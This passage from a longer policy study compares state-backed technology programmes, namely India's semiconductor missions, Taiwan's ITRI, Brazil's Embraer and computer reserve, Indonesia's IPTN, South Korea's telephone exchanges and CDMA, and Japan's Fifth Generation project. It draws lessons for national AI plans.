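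The structure of India's programme did more harm than the fire. India had put its whole effort into one plant. By 1989 Taiwan had UMC, TSMC and Winbond, which Yang had founded in 1987, so a fire at any one of them would have left the others working. India's loss from the fire was smaller than the amount Philips had just paid for a quarter of TSMC, and a government that wanted a chip industry could probably have covered it, at least before the currency crisis.

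### The India Semiconductor Mission since 2021

India tried again with incentive schemes in 2007 and 2012, which *India's semiconductor push* (Firoz, 2026) lists as forerunners of the present programme. Neither produced a large commercial chip factory. In December 2021 the government approved 760 billion rupees, worth about $10 billion then and $8 billion now, and set up the India Semiconductor Mission to spend it. In July 2026 the government approved a second phase of 1,275 billion rupees, or $13.5 billion.

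In the first phase, India's central government offered to pay half the cost of an approved plant. By mid-2026 it had approved 12 projects with a total investment of 1,640 billion rupees ($17 billion to $20 billion, depending on the exchange rate). Business Today's *From chips to fabs* (2026) uses the higher figure. The Hitavada's *India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026) lists one silicon chip factory, two factories for compound semiconductors (materials such as silicon carbide, which suit power electronics) and nine packaging plants. Packaging plants cut finished wafers into chips, enclose the chips and test them, which is skilled work but much easier than making the wafers.

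Five Indian plants were in commercial production by 17 September 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*). Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi run plants at Sanand in Gujarat, Suchi Semicon has one elsewhere in the state, and CDIL's is in Mohali, where SCL is also based. All five do packaging and testing. CG Semi's plant cost $870 million and can initially package 200 million chips a year (Stan, 2026, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*). Some of its operators trained in Malaysia, and it went from groundbreaking to commercial production in 27 months (Prokerala, 2026, *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*), compared with eight years for SCL.

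The silicon factory has gone less smoothly. Tata Electronics is building it at Dholera in Gujarat with technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, and it accounts for more than half of the total investment. Tata promised to make chips at 28 nanometres (0.028 microns), but Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, reports that it will begin at 90 nanometres, a process more than twenty years old. This may be a smaller setback than it seems, since ITRI also began with an outdated process and learned from it. The outcome depends on how fast Tata moves to newer processes, which won't be clear until some years after 2028. At the SEMICON India trade show in September, Tata announced foreign partnerships to speed up the work, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

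In November 2026 the Mission's chief executive, Amitesh Kumar Sinha, said that India had moved from designing policy to building an industry, according to IANS's *India's chip industry push moves from policy to execution under Semicon 2.0* (2026). The claim is fair for packaging but premature for capability, because one of the largest plants belongs to Micron, an American company that can take its knowledge elsewhere. India is stronger in design. The Mission has given design software to 105 companies, and by June they had sent 23 finished designs for manufacture.

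India in 2026 therefore looks a little like Taiwan in 1973, with a packaging industry, much of it reliant on foreign companies, and plans for more. Malaysia was in the same position in the 1970s and stayed there for decades, so packaging alone doesn't lead to chip-making. Taiwan next trained engineers in a public laboratory, ITRI, and about 13,000 of its staff had moved to industry by 2008. The India Semiconductor Mission mostly pays companies to build plants and relies on them to do the training. *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (Yadav, 2026) reports that the second phase will add four or five chip factories, while skills and research remain critical gaps.

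### The six questions

The table applies the six questions from the discussion of economic theory to the two Indian programmes and to Taiwan's.

| Question | Taiwan from 1973 | SCL | India Semiconductor Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it absorb existing technology first? | Yes, from RCA | Yes, from American Microsystems | Yes, from Powerchip and others |
| Did it train people before building plants? | Yes, while ITRI built the factory | Partly | Partly; officials report a skills gap |
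| Did its products face foreign competition? | Yes, above all after 1987 | Little | Probably; some plants already export |
| Did failures lose support? | Hardly tested | No clear decision for 17 years after the fire | Too early to tell |
| Could firms get foreign parts and licences? | Yes | Yes, when foreign currency allowed | Yes |
| Did funding last? | Yes | No | Five years so far, with more approved |

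Both early programmes began with a foreign licence, so a licence alone was not enough for success. They differed much more clearly in competition, sustained funding and the number of companies. The number of companies is also relevant to the fourth question.

Taiwan's record is weakest as a model for handling failures, because neither UMC nor TSMC ever needed to be dropped. Later evidence is a little better. ITRI's venture capital arm, which decided independently of the institute, typically turned down two-thirds of the spin-offs that ITRI was considering in 2012, and only about three in ten of those it backed succeeded. In 1994 the legislature halved ITRI's budget because critics thought it was helping industries that no longer needed help. Such cuts are rare in industrial policy, where support usually continues after it is no longer needed.

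### Luck, friends, returning engineers and the foundry

Taiwan may simply have been lucky in its timing. ITRI started quickly, so Taiwan had working companies when demand for computers took off in the 1980s. This mattered more than ITRI's choice of CMOS, a type of chip that uses little power. CMOS had only about 10% of the market at the time and many engineers preferred a rival type, but it turned out to suit personal computers and its share grew to about half. SCL also chose CMOS, so that choice can't explain why the two programmes diverged. Entry was also cheap then. Pan's estimate for the whole project, $10 million, is about 1% of the cost of CG Semi's packaging plant today, before allowing for inflation. A middle-income country that copied ITRI exactly would now pay far more.

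American goodwill probably made the transfer of technology to Taiwan deeper and quicker, but it doesn't explain a yield four times higher than RCA had guaranteed. RCA let 37 trainees learn almost everything it knew about running a chip factory, and the first leaders of Taiwan's advisory group included a former head of Texas Instruments and a former vice-president of IBM. India also got an American licence, but its relations with Washington were cooler, especially after its nuclear test in 1974, and its plant supplied a missile programme, which made cooperation awkward. The records don't show what American Microsystems taught SCL, so nobody can measure how much the two transfers differed. But RCA was not a leading chip maker, as Chang pointed out, and Taiwan got the same kind of help from companies in several countries by asking and paying for it.

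Chang and several of the engineers who led ITRI's project had studied or worked in America. The supply of such emigrants can't fully explain Taiwan's success, though it is often given as the reason, because India also had many engineers in American companies in the 1980s and few of them came home to make chips. The jobs waiting in Taiwan must have mattered too. Yang recalled that ITRI's projects worked as a "rallying cry" for Taiwanese abroad. If this is right, the programme was part of the reason they returned, and a government can influence whether emigrants come back. ITRI also had a source of staff that few countries could copy. By the 2000s the defence ministry was sending it about 400 conscripts a year, mostly graduates of the best universities, who worked there for at least four years instead of serving in the forces.

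The state programme explains only part of Taiwan's success. Much of the country's lead in advanced chips comes from TSMC's foundry model, which Chang introduced eleven years after the RCA licence and which no official had planned in 1976. The programme made that model possible, since ITRI supplied the engineers and the process, and the state supplied almost half of the capital when private investors were reluctant. But the same preparation could easily have produced only UMC, which began by making chips for watches and grew into a solid manufacturer. UMC in the 1980s is therefore a better guide to what a well-run programme is likely to produce. About nine years after ITRI was founded, UMC had a working factory and a trained workforce but was still behind the leaders.

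## Case histories: aircraft, computers and telephone exchanges in Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea

Brazil tried to build two technology industries at about the same time. The government founded an aircraft company, Embraer, in 1969, and in 1977 it began to close the market for small computers to foreign firms. By 1999 Embraer was Brazil's largest exporter. Most of the computer makers shrank or disappeared within a few years of losing their protection.

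Comparing Brazil's aircraft and computer industries removes most of the differences that made Taiwan and India hard to compare, but aircraft and computers are very different products. Indonesia and South Korea help with that problem because Indonesia failed with aircraft and South Korea succeeded with electronics, first in telephone exchanges and then in mobile phones.

### Embraer: a school, a laboratory and then a company

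Brazil's aircraft programme started with education. In 1945 the air ministry founded a research centre, the CTA, with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two years later the centre opened an engineering school, the ITA, with free tuition, lodging, food and health care for its students. A research institute followed in 1954, and Cassiolato, Bernardes and Lastres (2002), in *Transfer of Technology for Successful Integration into the Global Economy*, trace most of Embraer's early products and people to it. One of the institute's less sensible early projects, an aircraft meant to take off vertically and then fly like an ordinary plane, ended in a prototype of a two-seat helicopter. But the institute did not have to sell the helicopter, and its engineers had fifteen years of practice before the government asked them to run a business.

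Embraer began work in January 1970 with 150 employees, all from the CTA, and about $1 million in capital. It took on almost the whole aircraft department of the research institute, which then started no significant project for nearly two decades. Taiwan's ITRI handled the same kind of transfer better because it kept enough staff to go on improving its own process when others moved to UMC.

Embraer's first products were modest. They included a crop-spraying plane and the Xavante, an Italian military jet that Embraer built under licence after sending about 70 employees to train in Italy. In 1973 it launched the Bandeirante, a 19-seat turboprop (a propeller plane with turbine engines) for short routes. According to IDSA's *EMBRAER*, a French engineer, Max Holste, had designed it in 1965, and the company built more than 500. Embraer sold more than 350 of a 30-seat successor, the Brasília.

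Embraer also decided early to concentrate on aerodynamics, the fuselage and fitting the parts together, and to buy engines and electronics abroad. At most five countries were making aircraft engines with their own technology. Senior managers told Cassiolato and colleagues that the fuselage was the one key area in which they could not get satisfactory know-how from foreigners. By one estimate, Embraer could have raised the Brazilian share of each plane's value to about 50% by the mid-1980s, but the cost would probably have been prohibitive and the planes would have reached the market later.

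Embraer had to meet foreign standards from the start, because an airliner can't fly without a certificate that meets internationally agreed safety rules. But the company had some protection in light aircraft, which made up 315 of the 418 planes it built in 1980. Brazil had imported many small American planes until the air ministry brought in rules that amounted to a market reserve, and Embraer then assembled designs from the American company Piper. Protection alone therefore can't explain why Brazil's computer programme went badly.

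### Embraer's crisis and sale

Embraer nearly went bankrupt in the early 1990s. The end of the Cold War and a recession in regional aviation hurt its sales, and the government cut its orders and scrapped the export credit that foreign airlines expected. Cassiolato and colleagues also blame the company. Its managers cared more about technology than about money, started several large projects without the funds to finish them, and did little research into what airlines wanted. A turboprop that Embraer developed with Argentina was its biggest failure. As a state company it needed Congress's permission to take out loans, seldom got it, and had to borrow short-term at very high interest. It also lost a competition to supply 711 training aircraft to the American forces.

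Embraer cut about 8,000 jobs. The government paid for the redundancies and, in December 1994, sold the company for $265 million to a group of Brazilian investors and pension funds led by the Bozano Simonsen conglomerate. The new owners inherited the ERJ-145, a 50-seat jet that Embraer's engineers had begun in 1989 and that shared many components with the Brasília. They brought in foreign suppliers as partners to share the cost and financial risk. The table shows what followed, using figures from Cassiolato and colleagues.

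| Year | Share of sales made abroad | Profit or loss (million reais) | Regional jets built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 37% | −265 | 0 |
| 1994 | 40% | −310 | 0 |
| 1996 | 35% | −123 | 4 |
| 1997 | 84% | −33 | 32 |
| 1999 | 98% | +412 | 97 |

Embraer's 97 jets made up 45% of the regional jets that airlines received in 1999. Cassiolato and colleagues give most of the credit to more than 40 years of government support and treat privatisation as secondary. That seems about right for the aircraft, which state employees conceived. Privatisation probably mattered more for the finances, since a private Embraer could borrow without asking Congress and had to care about cost. Embraer clearly passes Mill's test of surviving without protection. Bastable's test, whether the benefits exceeded the cost, is much harder to apply because the cost includes decades of free engineering education, research, military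 orders and the losses before 1994.

### IPTN: the fast lane

Indonesia's aircraft company, IPTN, also began with other people's designs. Bacharuddin Habibie, an engineer who had studied in Germany, started it in 1976 with 500 employees, 17 of them engineers. IPTN built European and American helicopters under licence and made a transport plane, the CN-235, as an equal partner with the Spanish company CASA. By the mid-1990s it had about 16,000 employees and 2,500 engineers. Critics asked why Indonesia hadn't begun with something simpler, such as cars. Habibie told reporters "we wanted to take the fast lane", according to The Moscow Times' *Indonesia Reaches for Skies*.

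The aviation analyst Aboulafia (2007), in *September 2007 Letter*, writes that IPTN spent more than $2 billion in total and sold about 300 licence-built turboprops and helicopters, all at a loss. About $900 million went on the company's own airliner, the N-250, which leaves at least $1.1 billion for everything else, or nearly $4 million for each aircraft sold.

Outsiders could not check these figures while the state was funding the programme. IPTN never fully opened its books, Flight International reported in 1998, and Habibie was both the head of the company and the minister for research and technology. The state had put in $1.6 billion by mid-1996. A World Bank mission had sharply criticised the spending several years earlier, and the finance minister was trying to limit it. The programme still got another $185 million from the budget for replanting forests, which provoked unprecedented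 opposition inside Indonesia, according to Lewis, a correspondent for the same magazine. Embraer's managers had to ask Congress for a loan, which was slow and damaging. Habibie needed only President Suharto's approval, so he avoided that delay, but nobody scrutinised the spending as Congress would have.

The N-250, a 50-seat turboprop with fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, first flew on 10 August 1995 (Asia Times). Embraer had taken more than twenty years to go from 19 seats to 30 and then to a 50-seat jet. IPTN went from a joint design to a more advanced airliner of its own in one step, and had started planning a $2 billion jet, the N-2130, while the N-250 was still uncertified.

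In January 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia accepted a rescue from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF announced that the government's budget support and credit privileges for IPTN's aircraft would stop, "effective immediately". Habibie became president of Indonesia a few months later, but the support did not resume.

The IMF does not seem to be the only reason the plane was never finished, since private investors also declined to fund it. Doyle, who visited the factory for Flight International a few years later, reported the company's estimate that certification in the United States and Europe would have cost only $90 million more, on top of the $900 million already spent. But regulators had rejected the production processes used for the first two prototypes, so IPTN would have had to complete a third. Lewis reported that the company approached Boeing, British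 Aerospace and Deutsche Bank. It later approached a Hong Kong investor, who withdrew after the attacks of September 2001. It was a very bad time to raise money, but investors who believed the estimate could have had the aircraft for a tenth of what the company had spent, and none invested. Airlines were already turning from turboprops to jets, the market in which Embraer was winning its orders.

Indonesia kept some of its aircraft-making capability. IPTN, now Indonesian Aerospace, cut its staff from 15,570 to 9,500 but still made helicopters, aircraft parts and the CN-235, a modest plane it had designed with a partner. When Doyle visited, the company had orders for 15 CN-235s, 12 of them from the air forces of South Korea and Pakistan.

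### Brazil's computer reserve

Brazil's planners wanted "technological autonomy" in both aircraft and computers. For Embraer this meant the ability to design a plane, wherever the parts came from. In computers it came to mean Brazilian owners, Brazilian designs and, as far as possible, Brazilian parts. IBM could go on making mainframes in the country, but from 1977 the government shut foreign firms out of the market for smaller machines. It later extended this market reserve to many other devices and their components. In October 1984 Congress wrote the policy into an informatics law, which extended the reserve for another eight years.

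The reserve did attract Brazilian investors. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* finds that officials drew the country's banks and industrial groups into computers, built local technical skill and held back multinationals for more than a decade. Mexico bargained for less and got joint ventures in which foreign firms held minority stakes. While the reserve was still in force, Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* described Brazil as one of the world's major microcomputer makers. This was fair on output, but the machines were copies of American designs, mostly the IBM PC and the Apple, and the firms didn't export.

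Buyers bore the cost of Brazil's computer policy. Big companies and public agencies had to buy Brazilian machines, because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals turned to smugglers, who by one estimate had 65% of the whole PC market by 1991. The rules also hurt exporters such as car makers by making computer-controlled machine tools harder to get.

American firms also objected. In September 1985 the Reagan administration opened a case under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets the president raise tariffs against countries whose trade practices Washington judges unfair. Two years later Brazilian officials refused to license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system, saying that a Brazilian firm sold something similar. Reagan then announced tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian goods. Brazil gave way on software, and the United States never imposed the tariffs. The dispute weakened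 the reserve, but Brazilians ended it themselves. By 1990 the policy had little popular support, and the new president, Fernando Collor, had campaigned on removing it by the end of 1992, when the eight-year law was due to expire.

### How far behind Brazilian computers were

*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) uses prices to measure the result. The data came from price lists in the newspaper Folha de São Paulo and include 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian-made models from October 1984 to July 1992. Luzio and Greenstein's 1993 working paper describes the data in detail.

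A simple average of those prices would be misleading, because a computer of 1992 did far more than one of 1984. Luzio and Greenstein therefore used the hedonic method, which treats a computer as a bundle of features and estimates what buyers pay for each. In simplified form their equation is

ln(price) = constant + quarter effect + age effect + b₁·ln(memory) + b₂·ln(disk size) + … 

where the remaining terms cover features such as the processor type and whether the price included a monitor. They estimated b₁ at 0.36, so a machine with 10% more memory cost about 3.5% more. Once the equation has accounted for the features, the quarter effects show how the price of the same machine changed over time. Luzio and Greenstein then compared these prices with American ones, using a similar study of the United States.

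Brazilian firms improved quickly. Until 1990 the dollar price of a given machine fell by about 4.6% a quarter. But computers cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil than similar ones abroad. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. The published article puts the lag at three to five years and concludes that Brazil advanced more slowly than its potential competitors. In one set of figures in the working paper, however, American prices rose from 53% of the Brazilian level in 1984 to 79% in 1988, which suggests that Brazil was catching up, although the government was manipulating the exchange rate in some of those years. On either reading, Brazilian firms never reached the world price.

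This is close to the hopeless case in the earlier worked example of catching up, and the small market made it worse. Brazilian firms legally sold about 99,000 microcomputers in 1990, and the ten largest had around 80% of the market, so a typical leading firm made perhaps 8,000 machines a year. Firms also had to buy Brazilian components, and basic ones cost two to five times the world price.

After Collor took office, prices fell by about 15% a quarter, three times as fast as before, and the lag shrank to four years. Firms may have been charging more than they needed to while the barrier protected them. But they may also have been selling off stock that they knew would soon be worthless, so the faster fall doesn't prove that they could have matched world prices earlier.

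Luzio and Greenstein estimate that buyers lost the equivalent of nearly 20% of what the country spent on microcomputers. Their working paper had put the loss at 33%, or $716 million over five years. The estimate leaves out the harm to businesses that used the computers, so the true loss was probably higher. But part of what buyers lost went to Brazilian manufacturers as profit, so the country as a whole lost less than its computer buyers did.

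### What the computer industry left behind

Many engineers lost their jobs when the reserve ended, and others became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. Banking was the main exception. The bank Itaú had founded its own computer company, Itautec, in 1979, and other banks invested in similar firms. These banks wanted branch terminals and networks that could settle accounts quickly, because inflation reduced the value of payments that took days to clear. Prices rose by 4,593% from 1990 to July 1992. The banks employed engineers who knew how Brazilian branches worked.

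Itautec was still making cash machines two decades after Brazil's computer market reserve ended. Its skill lasted because it was solving local problems for demanding customers, the Brazilian banks, which companies copying the IBM PC were not doing. But the banks would surely have automated with imported machines if they had been free to buy them, so not all of the benefit came from the reserve.

### South Korea's telephone exchanges

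In the 1970s South Koreans commonly waited two or three years for a telephone, and a line the owner could resell cost as much as an apartment. The country was short of exchanges, the equipment that connects one caller's line to another's. Manufacturers abroad were moving from mechanical exchanges to digital ones, which are in effect large specialised computers. In February 1976 South Korean ministers decided that the country should develop its own. The project was tiny compared with the government's heavy-industry drive at the time.

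The job of developing the exchange went to the public laboratory that became the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI's *Leap Forward for Future Information Communications* describes how its engineers built prototypes with 96 lines, then 200, then 500, the last of which went into a working telephone office for trials in 1982. ETRI then asked for 24 billion won over five years, at a time when a large factory cost about 5 billion, and many people doubted that South Korea could do it. The TDX-1, with 9,600 lines, was running by 1984 and entered commercial service in March 1986.

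ETRI's design suited an inexperienced team. It spread the processing over hundreds of Z-80 chips, a cheap processor common in home computers, so different groups could build and test their parts separately. No local-content rule covered the chips, so the engineers could use a foreign one that worked.

The government also licensed foreign exchanges before ETRI had finished. Mani (2005), in *Keeping Pace with Globalisation*, reports that local manufacturers raised the domestic share of this equipment from 3% to 70% between 1984 and 1988. Four companies, Samsung, LG (then Goldstar), Daewoo and Hanwha, made the TDX. Their main customer was the state telephone company, Korea Telecom, which gave preference to local equipment but kept buying from Ericsson of Sweden and AT&T's successor Lucent, so it could compare the TDX with the best foreign exchanges on its own network. In 2003, a year after the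 state had sold its last shares in Korea Telecom, TDX exchanges still served 57% of the company's lines.

The TDX also made foreign exchanges cheaper. The average price of a digital exchange in South Korea fell from $491 a line in 1989 to $237 in 1993, and Mani cites the economist Lynn Mytelka's argument that a credible local alternative gives a government bargaining power. Electronics prices were falling everywhere, so the TDX can't have caused all of the drop. But if it caused only a tenth, about $25 a line, the saving on the 15.6 million TDX lines alone would be nearly $400 million, compared with 107 billion won (roughly $140 million) spent on research. This leaves out interest and the manufacturers' spending, but the difference is large enough to leave ample room for both. The telephone programme is the only one of these cases that looks likely to pass Bastable's test as well as Mill's.

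### From exchanges to mobile phones

The TDX team went straight on to mobile telephones. In 1989 the American company Qualcomm introduced CDMA, which lets many phones share the same radio frequencies by giving each call its own code. The American industry association had endorsed a rival technology three months earlier, and nobody had run a commercial CDMA network, but South Korea started a national CDMA project that year. According to the National Research Council of Science and Technology's *ETRI's CDMA Commercialization Technology Honored as a 'Milestone' by IEEE* (2024), ETRI led the work with Samsung, Goldstar, Hyundai, Maxon and the mobile carrier that is now SK Telecom, and the world's first commercial CDMA service opened in 1996.

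South Korea took a risk on CDMA, a mobile phone technology that Qualcomm originally designed. South Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm royalties and bought its chips. This let them enter a new generation of technology at the same time as the established firms, as Keun Lee recommends for latecomers. Exports made up 35% of CDMA sales, compared with 10% for the TDX telephone exchange.

Mani divides sales by public research spending and gets 47 for the TDX and 693 for CDMA. These ratios overstate what the public research achieved, because sales are not profits, the companies did research of their own, and South Koreans would have bought foreign phones and exchanges if local ones had not existed. What the manufacturers did next is a better measure of the exchange programme. Samsung's engineers moved from exchanges into mobile equipment, and by about 2004 mobile equipment was 94% of the company's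 telecommunications business and exchanges were 1%.

### The six questions again

| Question | Embraer | IPTN | Brazil's microcomputers | South Korea's exchanges and CDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it absorb existing technology first? | Yes, from Aermacchi and Piper | Yes, from several firms | Only by copying | Yes, licensed exchanges, then Qualcomm |
| Did it train people before building plants? | Yes, from 1947 | Partly | Partly | Yes, at ETRI |
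| Did its products face foreign competition? | Yes, except in light aircraft | Little | Only from smugglers | Yes, at home and later abroad |
| Did failures lose support? | Late, through the 1994 sale | Only when the IMF insisted | No, until protection ended for all | Hardly tested |
| Could firms get foreign parts and licences? | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Did funding last? | About 20 years | 21 years, then stopped at once | Protection lasted about 13 years | Yes |

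Indonesia's aircraft maker, IPTN, scores well on licences, parts and length of funding, so those three can't be enough for success. It scores worst on competition and on dropping failures, where the only judge of the company was the man who ran it. Long-term funding harmed Indonesia in this case because it let the programme grow for two decades without any outside check.

### Why Brazil did better with aircraft than with computers

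The Brazilian state protected both the aircraft and computer industries, wanted autonomy in both and had trained engineers for both. Domestic competition doesn't explain the difference in results either, since Embraer had no local rivals and the computer makers had many. Taiwan benefited from having several chip companies, but those companies sold abroad. Firms that compete only in a protected home market can all remain behind foreign producers.

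The clearest difference between Brazil's aircraft and computer programmes was that Embraer had foreign customers. A US airline could choose between the Bandeirante and other planes, while Brazilian ministries had to buy Brazilian computers. The supply of parts mattered nearly as much. Embraer bought the parts it could not make well, while the informatics rules pushed computer firms towards components that cost several times the world price. For governments planning AI capacity, the comparison supports importing chips and using open-weight models where they are better, and putting local effort into the design and integration that nobody abroad will do.

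The aircraft programme also demanded much less of Brazil's limited administrative capacity than the computer programme did. The air ministry had only one company to oversee, and it knew the product because the air force flew it. The informatics agency had to rule on hundreds of models from dozens of firms, and Luzio and Greenstein list its bureaucratic requirements among the reasons the programme failed.

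The speed of technological change probably mattered too, but not in the way Lee's theory predicts. The theory holds that short technology cycles help latecomers, yet Brazil did well in aircraft, where the Bandeirante stayed on sale for nearly two decades, and badly in computers, where a design was obsolete within a few years. Short cycles did help South Korea, which could license each new generation and buy the newest chips. Brazilian computer firms often couldn't, so each new generation left them with old or expensive parts.

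Judgements of these programmes also depend heavily on when they are made. In 1986 Brazilian firms sold 183,000 microcomputers, and the informatics policy seemed to be working. In 1994 Embraer lost 310 million reais, and a fair-minded observer could have called both programmes failures. Embraer's jet was then five years into development and had not yet flown.

Brazil's telephone exchange shows how easily a country can lose a capability it has acquired. Brazilian firms made their own digital exchange, the Trópico, which Cassiolato and colleagues describe as technologically advanced. In 1999 the American company Lucent took over two of the firms behind it, Zetax and Batik. Lucent preferred technology from its own laboratories and had little interest in Brazilian research. At the multinationals that bought into Brazilian telecommunications in those years, engineers who had developed new products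 often moved to production, quality control or sales.

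## Case histories: Japan's Fifth Generation project and Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor

Two other programmes resemble today's national AI plans more closely than aircraft or telephone exchange programmes do. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers for artificial intelligence. In 1996 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, announced a special zone intended to give the country a digital industry. Japan's project hit its main technical target, but few people outside it used the machines. Companies in Malaysia's zone eventually sold billions of dollars' worth of services a year, but the Malaysian firms among them grew slowly.

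### Japan's bet on logic

By the late 1970s Japan's computer makers had largely caught up with foreign ones, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted its next project to produce original technology. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which draws on Japanese participants' accounts, reports that roughly a hundred experts held more than a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 to choose the project's goal. They settled on computers that could reason with stored knowledge. The planners called these the fifth generation because vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips had defined the first four.

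The Fifth Generation planners decided to build everything around logic programming. An ordinary program lists steps for the computer to carry out, while a logic program lists facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove the answer from them. For example, it can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent from the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Logic seemed to suit both of the planners' aims, because experts' knowledge could go into the computer as rules, and many processors could test different rules at the same time.

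Each step of such a proof is an inference, and the planners measured speed in inferences per second. According to the British computer scientist David Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best systems for Prolog, the main logic language, ran at about 40,000 when the project was announced. The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second.

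### ICOT's staff, budget and machines

MITI set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Computer makers such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent it young engineers, mostly for three years at a time. Warren thought this a handicap, because ICOT could not choose most of its staff and lost them after three years. But Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considered it an effective way to bring researchers together, because Japanese researchers seldom changed employers.

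MITI paid the whole research budget, which Kahaner gives by stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–1992 | Complete prototype, then a year of evaluation | 24.6 |

The Fifth Generation project's total budget was about 54 billion yen, or $417 million at the conversion used in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993). This was a small sum for Japan, whose electronics and communications companies spent about 2,150 billion yen on research in 1990 alone, some forty times as much.

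ICOT first built the PSI, a workstation for a version of Prolog, and later a series of parallel inference machines (PIMs). IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five PIM models, one of them with 512 processors. That was about half the planned number, but ICOT passed 100 million inferences per second. Warren called this gain of more than a thousandfold in ten years quite remarkable.

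To get there, ICOT had to give up Prolog. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule, so it searches through the possibilities automatically. But Prolog could not describe several processes running at once and exchanging results, which parallel machines need. An ICOT researcher, Kazunori Ueda, therefore designed a simpler language in which the computer commits to the first rule whose conditions hold and never tries another. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on this design, which made the parallel machines workable. Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's deputy directors, considered it the project's most important achievement. But programmers now had to write the search themselves and decide how to divide the work between processors. Warren doubted that this still counted as logic programming in the original sense.

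### How ordinary chips caught up

In June 1992 ICOT held a closed workshop to get foreign scientists' views of its results. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists Fuchi as chairman and describes the guests as researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. The guests urged the two MITI officials present to keep ICOT open, and one guest, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992), compared the event to "psychological warfare" against the officials. Because the reviewers were friendly to the project, their criticism is more credible than their praise.

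They mainly criticised the hardware. By 1992 advanced commercial chips ran Prolog and similar languages at least as fast as ICOT's PSI workstations. Warren thought it very possible that commercial parallel computers would come close to the PIMs too if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. It was hard for ICOT's machines to stay ahead. By Furukawa's figures, the number of circuits on a chip quadrupled every three years. If speed rose at the same rate, a special machine ten times as fast as an ordinary one would lose its lead in five years unless its designers kept producing new versions. Commercial chip makers could spread the cost of each new version over a mass market, while ICOT had almost no users except its own researchers.

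In 1982, Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors, and building the PIMs gave them a little. Tick points out in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that they could presumably have gained that experience from a more conventional design.

The special hardware also kept users away from the software, which ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI offered the software free to anyone in June 1992, but ICOT had no full version for standard computers. It began work on one in a two-year follow-on project, after the main project had closed. ICOT's engineers wrote applications for chip design, molecular biology and legal reasoning, but mostly to demonstrate the system. Shapiro thought these showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives, and said that the people who need an application should develop it. Brazil's banks and South Korea's telephone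 company had been customers of that kind. South Korea also took a risk on CDMA, but a mobile operator was waiting to use the result.

Warren also blamed the plan's fixed phases, milestones and required machines, because nobody can plan ten years of basic research. A New York Times report of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reached a similar conclusion. Its reporter thought the technical path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since taken a different one, and Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a liability. Lasting funding is one of the six conditions that favour a programme, but MITI had tied the money to a particular kind of hardware.

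The Fifth Generation project was right that AI would need many processors working at once. Warren admired ICOT for applying them to problems very different from the regular, repetitive arithmetic that parallel computers usually did. Today's AI models run on thousands of processors, but nearly all of their work is that kind of arithmetic. A government could therefore have foreseen in 1982 that AI and parallel computing would matter and still have built machines unsuited to today's AI.

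A country that trains its own national model today runs a similar risk, because open-weight models from abroad may overtake that model before it is finished. Some of the work would keep its value, because a team could use the engineers' experience of training models, the local-language text and the local test questions with whichever model is best at the time.

### What Japan gained

Supporters of the project argue that critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that it succeeded in its aim of doing basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. Fuchi had made a similar point while the project was under way, when Creative Computing (1984) quoted him as saying that for short-term benefits "you don't need a national cooperative project." This defence is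 partly fair, because the planning committee did want to make a scientific contribution. But in 1982 Shapiro had understood the goal to be complete systems for the main computer applications of the next decade, and those never came into general use.

According to Tick, who had worked at ICOT, most foreign researchers saw the project's scientific vision as its great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. Warren also put its scientific impact first. Tick thought fewer observers had been able to judge its effect on the people involved. He described engineers from rival companies working side by side, regular contact with universities, an unusually high number of doctorates, and several researchers who left for new employers at a time when Japanese firms expected lifelong loyalty. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) also credits the project with valuable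 expertise in computer architecture and parallelism. *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), a statistical study by Branstetter and Sakakibara, found that firms which often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of that spending. This supports the use of such consortia in general, though not this project in particular.

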